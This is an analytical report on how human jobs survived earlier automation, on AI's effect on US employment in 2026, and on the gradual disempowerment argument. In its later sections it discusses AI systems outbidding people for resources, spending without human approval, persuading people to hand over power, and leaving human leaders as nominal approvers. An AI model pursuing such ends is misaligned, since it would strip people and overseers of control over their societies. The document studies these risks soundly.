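| Crews of ocean sailing ships | Over 90 years, from 1855 | Not in regular trade | Almost none | 24 per cent of world tonnage in 1910, then almost none | Masters' authority carried over to steamers |
| American farm horses and mules | Nearly 60 years, from 1902 | Yes, mostly for recreation | 26.7 million in 1918, under 3 million in 1960 | 3 per cent of pulling power by 1960 | None at any time |
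| Swiss makers of mechanical watches | 57 years so far, from 1969 | Yes | 90,000 in 1970, 65,000 in 2025 (including quartz) | About 1 in 280 new watches in 2008 | Brands decide what to make for a luxury niche |
| American telephone operators | 61 years on local calls, from 1917 | Yes | 182,000 in 1930, 153,000 in 1940, far fewer today | No local calls | Lost control of local connections |
| New York lift operators | Most went within 13 years of 1950 | Barely | 35,000 in 1950, 10,000 in 1963 | Almost none | Lost the decision when to stop from 1924 |
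| Flight engineers | Over 20 years, from 1965 | Not at most airlines | Almost none | None on new airliners | Passed to the pilots |
| Second airline pilots | No proven rival yet | Yes | At least one on each airliner | Monitoring, and some flying | Can disconnect the autopilot |
| Chess professionals | 29 years so far, from 1997 | Yes | Few | Every move in games between people | Little over what counts as a good move |
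| American radiologists | Too early to say | Yes | Up about 10 per cent in ten years | Final reading of publicly insured scans | Sign the report |

This section leaves out forecasters because bots matched them only in 2026, and people who review AI's work because good figures on them are hard to find.

Several of the roles that lasted a long time were just being replaced slowly. AT&T needed six decades to convert its exchanges because it had to change telephones, directories and prices as well as switchboards. Shipowners kept using sailing ships they had already paid for, and farmers kept their ageing horses. Mechanical watches and professional chess are different, because customers still pay for them long after quartz watches became more accurate and computers became better at chess.

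### What kept the old way in use

Sailing ships lasted longest where they were cheaper, on long voyages with cargo that could wait. But an advantage in some tasks may not be enough, because once a rival technology has taken over the other tasks, the remaining ones must cover the whole cost of upkeep. Farm horses still had a comparative advantage in some work when farmers sold them, but that work no longer paid for a year's feed and care. A cost advantage isn't necessary for survival, since mechanical watches are still made even though they cost more than quartz watches and keep worse time.

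Mechanical watches and human chess survive because customers want the old way for its own sake. Lift operators lost their jobs even though nervous passengers liked having them in the car. The building's owner paid their wages, and the reassurance they gave was an extra that the owner could drop. A chess organiser can't drop the players, because the audience comes to see them. Even this kind of demand may protect a product better than it protects the people who make it, as when prestigious watch brands stopped making their own movements.

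Horses prospered alongside railways because somebody had to cart goods to and from the station. This lasted only until motor vehicles could do the carting too.

Rising demand can also protect people when a machine takes over part of their own work. Suppose that each worker produces g times as much as before and the price falls in proportion. Customers then buy g^ε times as much, where ε is the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly purchases respond to price. The number of jobs changes by a factor of

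g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1).

When machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, output per weaver rose 50-fold (g = 50). The number of weavers would then more than double if the price elasticity of demand (ε) were 1.2, but fall by 86 per cent if it were 0.5.

Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* finds two phases in 200 years of data on American textiles, steel and cars. At first, demand grew so much that automation created jobs. Later, customers had most of what they wanted, and further automation reduced employment. Bank tellers were still in the first phase when Bessen wrote about them in 2016. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 per cent a year after 2000. That growth could last only as long as banks wanted more branches.

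American airliners carry two pilots partly because the law requires it. Rules or agreements also once protected the jobs of flight engineers and diesel firemen. Regulators dropped the rule requiring flight engineers on planes above a certain weight after 17 years, and arbitrators let railways eliminate most firemen's posts 26 years after the agreement that required them. Such protection becomes harder to defend when the worker no longer prevents accidents. The rule for second pilots has lasted better, partly because nobody has shown that one pilot would be as safe as two.

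Cost advantages and complementary tasks shrink as the competing technology improves. Legal rules and customers' preference for a human can outlast any technical improvement because they depend on what people choose, but that choice can become more expensive. If a human tutor charges $50 an hour and the price of an AI tutor falls from $40 to $1, choosing the human costs an extra $49 instead of $10. Some parents who would pay the extra $10 will refuse to pay an extra $49, unless they have also become richer.

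### Survivorship bias and Bessen's count

Sailing ships, mechanical watches and chess are popular examples because they lasted so long. Drawing lessons from such famous survivors risks survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its surviving members. Suppose that 100 roles face a better machine and ten still exist fifty years later. If historians write about eight of the survivors and eight of the 90 that vanished, half of the known cases will be survivors, although only a tenth of the roles survived. Roles that vanished suddenly, such as the lift operator, can also be overrepresented because their disappearance makes a good story.

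A list drawn up before the outcome was known avoids this problem. Bessen started from such a list, the occupations in the 1950 census, and found that automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator. His paper counts 271 occupations, while press accounts such as the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) give 270. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* adds that 32 occupations disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete. With the lift operator, that makes 38 lost occupations, or about one in seven.

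The count of one depends on a narrow definition of automation. Bessen classes telegraph operators as obsolete because customers stopped sending telegrams, whereas a machine took over the lift operator's tasks. If both kinds of loss count as technological, the total is six. That is still small, but the list cannot include occupations that machines eliminated before 1950, and it stops in 2010, before modern AI. The Census Bureau also merges occupations that become too small, so Bessen had to judge why each renamed or merged occupation had changed.

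Very large job losses can therefore occur even when few occupations are eliminated. An occupation that starts with 200,000 people and shrinks by 3 per cent a year will have about 32,000 left after sixty years. About five-sixths of the jobs will be gone, but the census can still list the occupation. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports an estimate by Jason Furman, who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work. The council had roughly 35 staff in his time. Furman was assessing what AI can do, not proposing cuts, but a council of ten would still employ economists.

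Work lost in one occupation can also move to another. Bessen found that average computer use was associated with about 1.7 per cent faster job growth a year in the occupations that used computers. But those occupations took work from others in the same industry, as graphic designers did from typesetters. After allowing for this, the gain was only about 0.45 per cent a year.

### What is different about AI

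Earlier machines usually took over some of a job's tasks and left the rest. If a machine can do each of a job's ten tasks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it can do all ten is p^10. With p at 0.5, that is about 0.1 per cent, so we would expect fewer than one of 270 such occupations to be fully automatable. With p at 0.9, it is 35 per cent, or about 94 of the 270. Tasks are not independent in practice, and a general-purpose system that can do nine of them probably has a better than average chance of doing the tenth. Bessen's low count of fully automated occupations may therefore reflect how narrow earlier machines were.

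People have overestimated automation before. In 2013, the researchers Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning specialists judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers. In 2016, Bessen pointed out that none of the 37 had been completely automated. Today's AI can do far more of an accountant's tasks than the software of 2013 could, but a firm may still want someone to deal with clients or take responsibility for the accounts.

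AI is also improving faster than most earlier technologies did. Manufacturers took 22 years after the first petrol tractors went on sale to build one that could weed between rows of growing maize. The best forecasting bots went from trailing professional forecasters by 20 points a question to a statistical tie in little more than a year. Firms may still take much longer to reorganise their work around AI, as AT&T did with dial telephones.

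Workers have usually escaped automation by moving to tasks the machine could not do. Young women who would once have become telephone operators became secretaries, and farm workers left for factories and offices. Education often helped. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) matched nearly two centuries of inventions to occupations and found that twentieth-century technology consistently raised demand for jobs that required more education and paid better. AI can already do much of the work in such jobs, and a worker who spends two years retraining could find that AI can by then do the new job too.

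Early evidence on recent graduates suggests that this escape may already be harder. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because some graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. By contrast, the employment rate hardly changed for young women who reached working age after their city's telephones went automatic.

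### American jobs in late 2026

The overall figures for the United States do not look like mass replacement by AI. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that about 178,000 people left the labour force that month, and that it had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Of the sectors Rainey lists, leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs, 31,000, and language models do little of that work. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI.

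White-collar work has done much worse than the rest of the economy. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The report extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million jobs, but there are only about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5 per cent. The shortfall comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs.

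That makes the loss easy to overlook, just as a fall in the number of foals was easy to overlook when most farms still had working horses. It also makes the cause hard to establish, because employers don't announce jobs they decide not to create. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate. A shrinking labour force could explain some of the shortfall, but not why white-collar employment fell by 700,000 after April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

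The report lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports these explanations. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the job losses in finance, information and business services to late 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. AI is therefore very unlikely to have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

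Better evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from comparing workers who are more and less exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, updated their 2025 study of young workers with payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap has widened since the first version, mainly because firms hired fewer young workers.

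The 19 per cent gap is relative, so employment in the more exposed occupations need not have fallen by 19 per cent. A fall of 11 per cent would produce the same gap if employment in the less exposed occupations had risen by 10 per cent. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors leave out technology firms or adjust for exposure to higher interest rates, so neither fully explains it. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They describe their results as descriptive rather than causal.

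Other researchers find no effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. EconoTimes reports that the Yale Budget Lab also found no link between its measures of AI use and employment in October.

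These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who takes a worse job still counts as employed. And if a fifth of graduates had highly exposed degrees and their employment fell by 5 percentage points, employment among all graduates would fall by only 1 point, which a survey could easily miss. The first version of Yale's analysis, which Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes, looked for a shift in the mix of occupations across the whole labour market. That would also miss a hiring freeze for beginners in a few fields, though it would reveal large-scale automation.

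Employers' own accounts are more positive. In a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters, reported in the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), 46 per cent of employers that had at least explored AI said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13 per cent said they reduced it. But these are percentages of employers, not jobs, and one bank that cancels 5,000 graduate posts can outweigh hundreds of small firms that each add a few.

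Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a small part of the change in employment. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 such layoffs since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month, though October's total was only about 1,200. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or keep quiet about its role. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares these losses with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres, but few of the marketers and designers who lost work could take those jobs.

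AI has probably reduced hiring of young people for work it can do. No study yet shows how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs this explains, but it is unlikely to explain all of them because the white-collar decline started early. Experienced workers may have less protection than the present figures suggest. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports both that estimate and the bank's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions. Goldman expects little hiring or firing in 2027 and larger displacement in later years, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026).

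## Whether surviving niches answer the argument for gradual disempowerment

Even if many human jobs survive AI, people could lose influence over their societies. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. Their argument is about why economies, states and cultures serve people, so a surviving job counts against it only if the job helps people keep some control.

### The argument in four premises

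The paper by Kulveit and colleagues makes six claims, which come down to four premises:

1. AI becomes more competitive than people in almost every social function, from office work and government to art and companionship.
2. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
3. As AI takes over what people contribute, institutions need them less and have less reason to serve them.
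4. Votes, property and consumer choice will not make up for the loss.

If all four are true, people will eventually be unable to command resources or influence their own future. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power, because a firm that keeps people in charge loses customers to faster and cheaper rivals, and a government that does so risks falling behind other countries. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement happen sooner.

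The dependence on people is easiest to see in the state, because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families may have nobody to defend it. Even autocracies have had to educate their people to compete economically, and the paper gives this as one reason South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations later. Culture has depended on people too, since an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it harmed people.

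Kulveit and colleagues argue that one system's influence on another can spread harm as well as correct failures. A government can regulate a market, but tobacco companies used their money to sway both lawmakers and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also make people rely more on another. If the state pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI, nobody starves, but people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them.

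*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed online critique, asks why the three systems would not keep one another serving people, given that they start out doing so fairly well. The answer depends partly on how well they serve people now, and *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* suggests the paper may have misjudged this. If feedback between citizens and governments is already weak, AI has less to erode, but there is also less to rely on for correcting the problem.

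### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or get richer, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because firms stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on.

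A simple calculation shows how relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment. Suppose that people direct 90 per cent of spending today and AI systems pursuing their own ends direct the other 10 per cent. After general inflation, people's spending grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI systems' spending grows by 15 per cent.

| | Today | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
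| Spending directed by people | 90 | 163 | 294 |
| Spending directed by AI | 10 | 164 | 2,679 |
| People's share | 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 10 per cent |

After 40 years, people spend more than three times as much as today, although their share of total spending has fallen to a tenth. They can buy much more of most goods, but nobody can make more land. If the price of land has risen in line with total spending, which is about 30 times higher, a family that spends the same fraction of its income on land can afford only 11 per cent as much as before. A family that already owns its land is safe as long as the law protects its title.

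David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, described a similar sequence in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects goods and services to become cheaper and better at first, perhaps for a long time, with little pressure to disempower people further. In his account, the danger comes after the machine economy has doubled often enough to make some basic resource scarce. Duvenaud calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument and accepts that people might keep a small income from the machines forever. The case for relative disempowerment is therefore stronger than the case for absolute disempowerment.

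### What a surviving niche protects

Evidence from older technologies qualifies the premise that AI will outcompete people almost everywhere. Professional chess and mechanical watches survived the arrival of better machines because some customers were paying for something other than performance. Some human roles will probably survive for the same reason.

Human niches could survive while contributing little to the economy. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it does not. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay exclusively human even as labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Live music, for instance, might always need musicians, but the economy would keep growing even if they all went on strike.

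Being hard to replace gives workers power as well as income. In 1945, New York's lift operators could disrupt the city's offices by striking, because tenants could not easily reach their desks without them. An attendant kept on for company in an automatic lift still has a job but has lost the bargaining power that once came with it, because passengers can press the buttons themselves during a strike.

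Some roles carry real authority. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and if enough soldiers refuse, the government cannot carry out its order. An airline captain can refuse to take off. The two assessors in the hypothetical insurance company, however, can object to a payment but cannot stop it, and a chess professional controls only her own moves. If most surviving niches are like professional chess, they don't answer the rest of the disempowerment argument.

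Even a niche with authority may protect only the people in it. If a government replaced 200,000 soldiers with autonomous weapons commanded by 200 officers, the officers could still refuse an order, so human control would survive in a sense. But the government would have to keep only 200 people loyal, and it could choose them carefully. An army of 200,000 is more likely to include people from every town and most social backgrounds.

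People can also keep a role while supplying less of the judgement in it. For example, a minister who follows one AI system's advice to sign laws that another drafted holds a powerful office but may contribute little to the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Even if these teams' work consistently fails to reflect human values, it could drive out unaided human work if it is cheaper or better in other ways.

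Which jobs survive may also affect how well people use their votes. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) models people as learning about public policy partly through work, and learning more from broad responsibilities than from narrow ones. A hospital manager, for example, probably learns more about health policy than a clerk who checks one kind of invoice. If AI saves even slightly more labour in broad jobs than in narrow ones, firms will automate the broad jobs first.

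The model's social planner also values voters' understanding, so it would automate the narrow jobs and keep the broad ones as long as the difference in savings is small. This choice reduces output very little, while automating the broad jobs would lower understanding by an amount that does not shrink with the difference in savings. The result depends on how much people learn about policy at work, but it gives a reason to care about which niches people keep as well as how many.

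### Kings who kept the title

Critics often reply that people will still hold the formal positions of power. In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit answers with the example of the British monarchy. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from officials who collected customs for the Crown in the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no control over either, even though the office has survived.

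A commenter objects that kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war. James II defied Parliament and lost his throne, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what could happen if they refused. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others, which is much closer to the sudden scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to move away from.

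The objection is a good one, but it doesn't change the more important part of the comparison, which is that a title did not protect kings once other people had the means to govern or fight without them. Kings are weaker evidence for absolute disempowerment, since Britain's royal family is still very rich.

The same discussion suggests that persuasion explains some of the change. Most of the best writers were commoners, kings and aristocrats read their work, and some of these readers came to believe that ordinary people should have more power. AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch might similarly persuade them to hand over power. The commenter who suggested this doubts that the parallel is exact, because the French court put up with Voltaire's hostility when witty writers were scarce, whereas even a small budget might pay for plenty of engaging AI content that takes humans'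 side.

### Landowners who missed the factories

Duvenaud's other historical example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Its members owned the land, had political connections and often knew the new industrialists, yet they mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. As Duvenaud understands the history, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

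The example suggests that owning most of today's assets does not guarantee a share of future ones. But aristocrats with coal under their land or a growing city around it could do very well, and the others were free to buy railway shares. The wealth that aristocrats missed went to other people, whereas in the scenario that worries Kulveit and colleagues, much of the new wealth would serve no human purpose.

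### Oil states and pensioners

Rentier states are the closest present-day test of what happens when governments need their citizens less. They get much of their revenue from a source such as oil rather than taxes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and governments can use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

A protest in which people stop working and spending puts less pressure on a government that relies less on taxing wages and household spending. If a tenth of taxpayers stop work and buy nothing, a government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from these taxes loses about 8 per cent of its income, while one that gets only 10 per cent from them loses 1 per cent.

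*Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. It predicts that once most tax revenue comes from AI, governments will lose the incentive to look after their citizens, as oil states have, and argues that they should pass the tax before then. The tax would raise money to support people who lose their jobs. But it would also make AI a larger source of public revenue, so it cannot by itself stop governments from becoming less dependent on their citizens.

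Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one and provides generous public services. Alaska pays residents a dividend from its oil revenues. The United Arab Emirates gives its citizens free schooling and health care, but very little say in government. Evidently, a state can treat people well without needing their taxes. The difference between Norway and the Emirates suggests that institutions built before the money arrives matter a lot.

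These cases test only part of the argument, because all three places still need people to run schools, hospitals, police forces and most businesses. If Norway's citizens stopped working, its government would soon be unable to function. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy when machines could replace nearly all its workers.

Pensioners are another counterexample. Most of them no longer work, yet they vote, own property and receive care, and politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. In January 2025 Matthew Barnett used pensioners in an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues to show how people could live well on savings, investments and welfare after AI takes over most work. He added that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, but that the law protects most people from being robbed or killed.

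Pensioners show that the law can protect people whom the economy no longer needs. But they have the support of workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that abandoned pensioners would also anger the people it relies on. If AI replaced the workers as well, both groups would have to depend on their votes and legal rights.

### Whether owning the machines is enough

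*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most developed case that people will stay in control through ownership. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, developers can copy them so cheaply that competition pushes wages down to the cost of computing, leaving the systems nothing to save. If wages still exceed that cost, governments can tax the surplus and give it to people. AI advisers could also invest on people's behalf, so owners would not need to understand the new economy.

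This argument works better for humanity as a whole than for most individuals. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that the ability to work is naturally spread across the population, because nobody can accumulate extra brains, while ownership of capital is concentrated and ownership of AI services is even more concentrated.

Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of income and everyone earns the same wage, while the richest tenth receive 70 per cent of the income from capital. The other nine-tenths then get 66 per cent of all income. If labour's share falls to 5 per cent and ownership does not change, they get 33 per cent. All income still goes to people, as the critique says, but the share going to nine-tenths of them has halved.

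The critique's author accepts this. He expects power to become concentrated in a small group of owners, executives and officials, which he thinks is far more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. If developers have solved the problem of making AI do what people want, he guesses that the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want. He argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and are few enough to reach an agreement.

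Kulveit doubts that large institutions work this way. He argues that a president or chief executive often serves the organisation more than they control it. An AI system that faithfully served a government might therefore leave the nominal leaders approving decisions they did not make. If the system instead served the president personally, the country would be moving from a republic towards a dictatorship. A co-author suggests that leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI systems take over afterwards. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits.

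Ordinary citizens lose influence whether or not a small elite keeps control. The dispute over elite control matters more for deciding how to respond, because an elite that still has power can at least be persuaded, voted out or overthrown.

Ownership also depends on the state to enforce it. Today, somebody who loses their savings can usually go back to work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing to fall back on. In a world without wages, almost everyone would be in the pensioner's position. A participant answering on Kulveit's behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Supporters of the critique replied that the same rules would also stop most AI systems from investing, so the rules would favour the few people allowed to invest.

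To make people less dependent on yearly handouts, the critique proposes that governments tax AI and use the revenue to give everyone some capital. People would have to invest it and could spend only the returns. This would give them a more secure claim than a welfare payment. The government could still change the rule or seize the assets, but it would have to do so openly and to everyone at once.

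Kulveit objects more generally, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, that economists model a world with human-level AI by changing a few numbers and leaving the structure of society as it is. Most such models take property rights for granted, for example. But if society could change that much, comparisons with kings and oil states also become less reliable.

### Whether votes and consumer choice are enough

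*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, briefly makes the political reply that people will still have the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The disempowerment argument doesn't require them to lose these rights, and voters who see their influence declining could demand laws to protect it.

Duvenaud expects voters to demand laws that protect jobs and keep people in charge, and to be disappointed. He told Wiblin that politicians will promise such laws, but a country that keeps those promises may fall behind its rivals, so whichever party wins will break them. He notes that no government held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. The cases in this report suggest that voters have more influence than he expects. American law still requires a second pilot in airliners and a physician's signature on publicly insured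 scans. But neither rule has yet faced much foreign competition, and both would become more expensive to keep as machines improved.

Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict protest. Most people today have jobs and cannot block roads every day, but if 30 or 40 per cent of adults had nothing else to do, a state might see their activism as a threat to its survival. It would also have less reason to let them move freely, since it would not need them at work. Wiblin saw a tension here, because people with more free time and AI assistants would be more politically effective than before. Duvenaud agreed and said this was why governments would crack down. Their success would depend heavily on whether they still needed human police and soldiers.

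*By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that governments turn hostile. It argues that AI that replaces labour makes existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge, while giving society less reason to care about people. Votes would then be one of the few sources of influence most people had left, and people would have to rely on them for influence that once also came from strikes, taxes and military service.

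Consumer choice has a similar weakness. According to the critique, even if AI makes most films, songs and news, people with money will decide what sells, and those who choose harmful content will visibly do badly. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want. For example, he thinks anonymous social media accounts have influenced Elon Musk's views, although the people running them may have less than a ten-millionth of his wealth. Swiss watchmakers also helped change what buyers valued within about a decade. Persuasion can increase demand for human work too, so whether that demand rises or falls depends on who does the persuading.

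### Whether losing relative influence is bad

Barnett draws the opposite lesson from the English aristocracy. Most people now think its decline was good, because everyone else gained from industry and individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse. He argues that people could likewise trade peacefully with AI systems that have different goals, and both could gain. AI systems might also have interests that deserve moral consideration, in which case he sees no impartial reason to put human power ahead of everything else.

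According to the critique, it could also be wise to hand decisions to an AI system that really shares people's aims, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. Similarly, someone who follows a good doctor's advice has not lost control of their health in any way that matters. This is a serious challenge to the assumption that any loss of human influence is a disaster.

Barnett's argument is weakest if AI systems' interests later conflict with people's. In a reply to Barnett, Ian Turner asked what people would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. He also asked whether people's investments would earn as much as the AI systems' own. If they earned less, people's share of the wealth would shrink every year. Barnett's own wage model allows for AI to push wages below what people need to live on, so his optimism depends on property and law.

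Duvenaud answers the moral argument by saying that people do not have to choose now. If they stay in control and later decide that the world should contain many AI systems with rights and wealth, they can bring that about, but if they lose control first, they may get a future that neither they nor any thoughtful AI system would have wanted. This is persuasive if waiting does little harm, but less so if AI systems already have interests that people are ignoring.

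### How much time institutions provide

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, do not directly discuss gradual disempowerment, but their view bears on it. They expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on what AI can do. They describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. AT&T's six-decade conversion to dial telephones fits their view of the pace of change.

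They also doubt that AI is advancing equally fast at everything. They see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If that gap lasts, people will keep more of the difficult and influential work for longer. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly deny that human-level AI is a reason to expect a bureaucracy that no longer needs people.

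The disempowerment argument assumes small steps, so slow change is compatible with it. Part of the argument is that economic growth and apparent prosperity could mask the shift in power. The critique takes the more hopeful view that a gradual problem, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to study it and respond, with help from AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a related assumption in the gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Voters and governments may well interrupt that progress if they see the harm early enough.

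However, the opportunity to respond may not last. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people delegate to AI because they are less efficient than it is, lose their own abilities as a result, and then find further delegation increasingly hard to resist. The loss of abilities has some support, since pilots and doctors can lose skills they seldom use. Slow institutions therefore help most if people use the extra time to preserve skills and legal powers they might need later.

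### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they propose several ways to detect it. The table adds two measures that follow from their argument: where tax revenue comes from and which decisions people can still reverse.

| Measure | Possible sign of lost influence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | A long fall | High pay for a few people could hide losses for the rest |
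| Share of tax revenue from wages and household spending | A long fall | Citizens may keep strong political rights, as in Norway |
| AI spending that no person approves | A rise | The AI systems may be buying what people want |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | A rise | A manager who approves everything still looks like a human decision-maker |
| Important decisions that people can reverse | Fewer, or at greater cost | A power that people seldom use may still deter bad decisions |

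Labour's share of income is the easiest measure to follow. The paper puts it at around 60 per cent in the United States for more than a century, so a lasting fall to 40 per cent would be a striking change, though it would not show who had gained. The sources of tax revenue are a closer measure of political influence, because they show how much a government would lose if its citizens stopped cooperating.

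The ability to reverse decisions is the most direct measure, but a legal right to reverse them is not enough. Before the hypothetical insurance company installed its AI system, its 200 assessors each settled 250 claims a year. If the directors switched the system off, the two remaining assessors could settle only 500 of the 50,000 claims a year, so the directors would have no practical way of running the company despite their full authority to switch it off. A useful test would be to make organisations reverse a sample of automated decisions, or run for a day without the system, and record the cost and delay.

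*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it permanently. It defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence combined with the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. A year after the layoffs, the insurance company could probably rehire many of its former assessors. After twenty years, most would have retired, and the company might have nobody left who could train replacements.
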